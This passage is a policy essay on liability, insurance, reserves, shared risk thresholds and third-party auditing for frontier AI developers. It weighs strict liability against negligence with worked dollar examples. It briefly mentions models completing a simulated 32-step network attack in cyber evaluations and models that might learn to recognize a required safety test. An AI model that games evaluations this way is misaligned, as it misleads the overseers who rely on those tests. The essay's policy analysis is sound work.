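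American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) rejects the requirement that the activity be uncommon. As long as courts apply that requirement, AI companies can argue that AI is now too common for strict liability.

A legislature could declare the development of frontier models abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for states published in July 2026, does this. According to its findings, liability for such activities applies "without regard to fault, defect, or compliance with industry practice." The bill covers catastrophes that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, do more than $1 billion in property damage or badly disrupt critical infrastructure. For harm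 on nearly the same scale, the Illinois bill SB 3444 would have shielded developers from liability if they had not been reckless.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make each developer that contributed to an AI model liable for the whole loss, and would stop developers from shifting that liability to their customers by contract. The institute's main argument, in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), is that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence.

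AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that judges without technical expertise could shape AI development in unintended ways. This objection is stronger against negligence than against strict liability, because negligence requires judges to decide how a company should have trained and tested its model. Under strict liability, judges would still face hard questions about what caused the harm, for example if a terrorist had used three companies' models and a textbook.

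### When a catastrophe costs more than the company is worth

The model bill does not require companies to have insurance or reserves, so Larch's maker, worth $100 billion, would still refuse the earlier $20 million safeguard. The safeguard halves a 2 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which would save the public an average of $100 million a year. It would save the company only $10 million, because the company cannot lose more than it is worth.

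Shavell points out that a negligence rule sometimes works better for companies with limited assets, because a careful company avoids liability altogether. The table shows the yearly cost to a somewhat larger company, worth $150 billion, if no rival has the safeguard.

| | Strict liability | Negligence, if the court calculates the right level of care | Negligence, if the court follows custom |
|---|---|---|---|
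| Without the safeguard | $30 million | $30 million | $0 |
| With the safeguard | $35 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Does the company buy it? | No | Yes | No |

Negligence would therefore make this company safer than strict liability would, if the court judged care accurately. But if the court followed custom, the company would save nothing by doing more than its rivals. Strict liability would then be better, since the company would buy the same safeguard if it cost less than $15 million.

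Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticized SB 3444, proposes a way around the limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would use punitive damages in smaller cases to charge companies for the risk of catastrophes they could never fully pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. It would be unable to pay for $900 billion of the harm, or $90 million a year on average. If its model also has a 1 in 100 yearly chance of causing a $1 billion accident, a court could add $9 billion in punitive damages to the $1 billion in compensation for that accident. Those punitive damages would also average $90 million a year, so the company's expected liability would equal the expected harm.

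Weil would allow these punitive damages even if the company had not been malicious or reckless. This would remove the most reliable legal protection a company now gets from following industry practice, which is protection against punitive damages. A court would also have to estimate the cost of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Punitive damages of nine times the compensation would be hard to defend, given that three states are already asking an appeals court to limit Tesla's to three times.

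A company could also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large danger. In the example, doing so would save it $100 million a year, and the public would lose the warning that small accidents give. Weil concedes this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and answers that damages should depend heavily on how closely the small harm is tied to the large one. The principle is right, but courts would need to know a great deal about AI to apply it.

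Van der Merwe and colleagues see lawsuits as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees, arguing in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses the central problem directly. Weil has a good case when companies can pay for the accidents they cause, but for the largest catastrophes the argument depends on courts awarding punitive damages of a kind they have never awarded.

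### Insurance and reserves

A law could instead require AI companies to carry insurance against catastrophes. If an insurer could cover the full $1 trillion and estimate the risk correctly, Larch's maker would pay a premium of about $200 million a year without the safeguard and $100 million with it, so the $20 million safeguard would pay for itself.

This works only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. Otherwise the company pays the same premium whatever it does, and has even less to lose from an accident than it did without insurance. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance can reduce care in that case, and that banning liability insurance may be better.

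In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage beyond their own assets. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms' environmental record improved substantially. They broke fewer water protection rules, while large drillers' record did not change (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019). Part of the improvement came from the worst small firms leaving the business. Insurers based premiums partly on each driller's safety record, but no AI company has a record of catastrophes that an insurer could study.

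The insurance now on sale is also small compared with the possible losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists specialist policies of $25 million and $50 million, and reports that insurers including AIG have filed to exclude some AI risks from coverage. A $50 million policy would cover 0.005% of a $1 trillion loss.

Nuclear power had a similar problem. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a solution for AI like the one used for nuclear power, in which the developer alone is liable, regardless of fault, up to a limit that it must insure. The limit makes insurance possible but does not limit the actual harm, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes about the American nuclear law. Insurers and companies would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over this.

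Even an insurer that could pay for only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe might prevent some catastrophes by inspecting companies and refusing to insure careless ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes insurers that enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but also insurers that charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged them to tick boxes and hide information. An insurer of the second kind would just be selling companies insurance and protection from blame, without making them safer.

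Trout proposes a narrow requirement that AI companies insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The leading AI companies would then pay for each other's disasters and have a reason to police each other, as nuclear operators do through INPO. Trout would also ban companies from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. A single insurer wouldn't need to undercut competitors, but if it misjudged a risk, no other insurer would offer a second opinion. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

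Lawmakers could also make companies set money aside. A reserve stops owners from taking profits out of a company before its victims can claim them, but the amount has to be realistic. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of 13 American states, the bonds that oil and gas companies had to post were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. That cost is far easier to predict than the cost of an AI catastrophe. If lawmakers required every developer to have enough assets to make the $20 million safeguard worthwhile, the minimum would be $200 billion, and only a few very large companies could stay in the field.

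A tax on expected harm would avoid this problem. Larch's maker could never pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe, but it could easily pay $200 million a year in tax, and it would buy the safeguard because doing so would halve the tax. The government would have to estimate the risk, though, as an insurer would.

### A minimum for every company

Risk is hard to estimate partly because each AI company measures it differently. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed common minimum thresholds that outsiders could check. A company could set stricter thresholds but not looser ones, so it would no longer feel pressure to weaken its own when a rival did.

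For deliberate misuse, they measure danger by expected harm. They estimate that public access to a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to worldwide cybercrime losses of roughly $500 billion. Access controls would have to cut that added harm by about 98.5% to bring it below $1 billion a year. These estimates depend heavily on the researchers' own assumptions and leave out how AI helps defenders.

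To apply the proposed cyber threshold, which doesn't depend on the dollar figures, testers would give a model a fixed amount of computing and see whether it could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A model would need stronger safeguards if the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate was above zero. A single success is enough to meet this condition, so the chance of crossing the threshold depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 18% chance of crossing it in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. The proposal sensibly requires testers to fix the number of attempts in advance.

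GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both released in April 2026, were the first of the tested models to complete the attack. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10 in the later of its two evaluations. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards at this level of ability. Anthropic's did not, although Anthropic still restricted its model. The common threshold would have applied to both models.

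For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support a number. An attacker has to succeed at a chain of steps, from planning to release. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of completing the planning and a 1% chance of completing the practical steps that follow, for an overall chance of 0.5%. A model that guaranteed successful planning would raise the overall chance only to 1%, while a model that raised the chance of completing the practical steps to 10% would raise it to 5%. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge, no standardized test covers the whole chain, and almost no comparable attacks have occurred that could be used to check an estimate. Companies could have complied precisely with a published number, but it would have given the public very little protection.

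Their threshold for automated AI research is less convincing. They looked for the "minimum common denominator" of three companies' policies and set the threshold at AI progress five times faster than the trend for at least three months. This resembles the offshore drilling standards that almost any company could meet. METR calculated from Anthropic's August figures that progress there was 1.97 times the normal rate, which nearly met Anthropic's own threshold. If the two measures are comparable, the common threshold would be far from being met.

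No authority could enforce these thresholds yet. California can punish a company for breaking its own framework, but not for falling below a minimum that all companies share.

### Auditors and who pays them

An audit can show whether a company did what a threshold or law required. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts examine confidential information about a company's models, security and decisions. It describes four levels of assurance. Its cost figures are loose estimates, and its dates for the two highest levels assume large investments.

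| Level | Time and cost | What auditors could find | What they could miss | When possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Obvious dangers and gaps in documents | Practice that differs from the documents | Already |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Carelessness, selective reporting, broken policies | Problems outside the sample; skilled fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
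| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Very skilled deception; weaknesses shared by the whole industry | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Completely new ways to cheat | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and, soon, the second level for the most advanced companies. Only the second can reliably expose decoupling, because auditors at the first level take most of what the company tells them on trust. Even the second level costs little compared with the $20 million safeguard, so price is a poor reason to refuse it.

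An audit can also help shield a company from blame. After a catastrophe, a company could tell a jury that independent experts had approved its safety practices, even if they had only spent three weeks testing one model and found nothing obviously wrong. American judges often accepted employers' antidiscrimination policies without asking whether they worked, and might treat an audit certificate the same way.

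The danger is greater if the company chooses and pays its auditor. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a client it expects to keep for ten years, and a critical report would give it a 50% chance of losing that client. Publishing the report would cost it about $5 million in expected revenue. Brundage and colleagues want auditors not to depend on any one client, and they want an official body to oversee auditors, like the one Congress created for accountants after the Enron scandal. They also call for other ways of paying auditors, and at the third level someone other than the company would have to pay. A regulator could collect the fees and assign the auditors, which would remove most of the incentive to please the client.

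They would also require each report to state its level of assurance, and each certificate to lapse when the model or its safeguards change significantly. This would make it harder for a company to use last year's limited audit as proof that this year's model is safe.

Good auditors are scarce, and AI Frontiers warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safety. Several contributors to the auditing proposal belong to organizations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits, though they are also most likely to know what a superficial test misses.

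### Protecting only the best practice

A safe harbor usually gives companies a reason to reach the required level of safety and stop. Lawmakers could keep that level rising by protecting only companies that match the best practice at any of their peers.

Suppose legal protection is worth $30 million a year to each of twelve companies, and a new safeguard costs each of them $20 million. If the law protects the usual practice, none of them gains protection by adding the safeguard. If it protects only the best practice and one company adopts the safeguard, the other eleven must adopt it too or lose their protection.

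But the first company has no reason to act, because it already has protection. It would spend $20 million and only make trouble for its rivals. All twelve might quietly agree to leave things as they are. A narrower safe harbor that covered punitive damages but not compensation would help. A company would still save money by preventing harm, so it might go first.

"Best" also needs a limit, or companies would have to copy expensive safeguards that do almost nothing. Hand's formula could limit it to safeguards that cost less than the harm they prevent. Even then, the standard could be demanding. In SaferAI's ratings, the peer ceiling was 54% and the best company scored 34%, so no company would have qualified on the text of its framework. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a safe harbor, but theirs would protect auditors and safety researchers who follow established best practices, not the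 companies they examine.

### Why companies should not all use the same safeguard

Any rule that makes companies more alike can also spread a mistake. Suppose twelve companies each use a safeguard with a 10% chance of a hidden flaw. If they all use the same safeguard, there is a 10% chance that all twelve fail together. If they use different safeguards whose flaws are independent, the chance that all twelve fail is close to zero, but the chance that at least one fails is 72%.

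Whether a shared safety standard lowers risk depends on the danger. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model with a weak filter, so it would be safer for twelve companies to share a filter that works than to use twelve different ones. But if a flaw in the shared standard made AI agents damage the systems they run on, simultaneous failures at all twelve companies could be far worse than a failure at one, because customers would have no sound model to switch to.

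Variety also makes it possible to learn what works, because if every company uses the same filter, nobody can tell whether another would work better. Regulators can keep some of this benefit by requiring a result, such as a filter that withstands a certain number of hours of expert attack, and letting each company choose its method. Every company would then have to meet the same minimum, and testers could see which filters lasted longest.

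A required test can be wrong too, especially if models learn to recognize it. Brundage and colleagues favor a large and varied group of auditors partly for this reason. At the highest level they describe, several teams would check a company without relying on each other's tools. A regulator could do something similar much sooner by assigning each company a new auditor every few years, who might catch what the last one missed.
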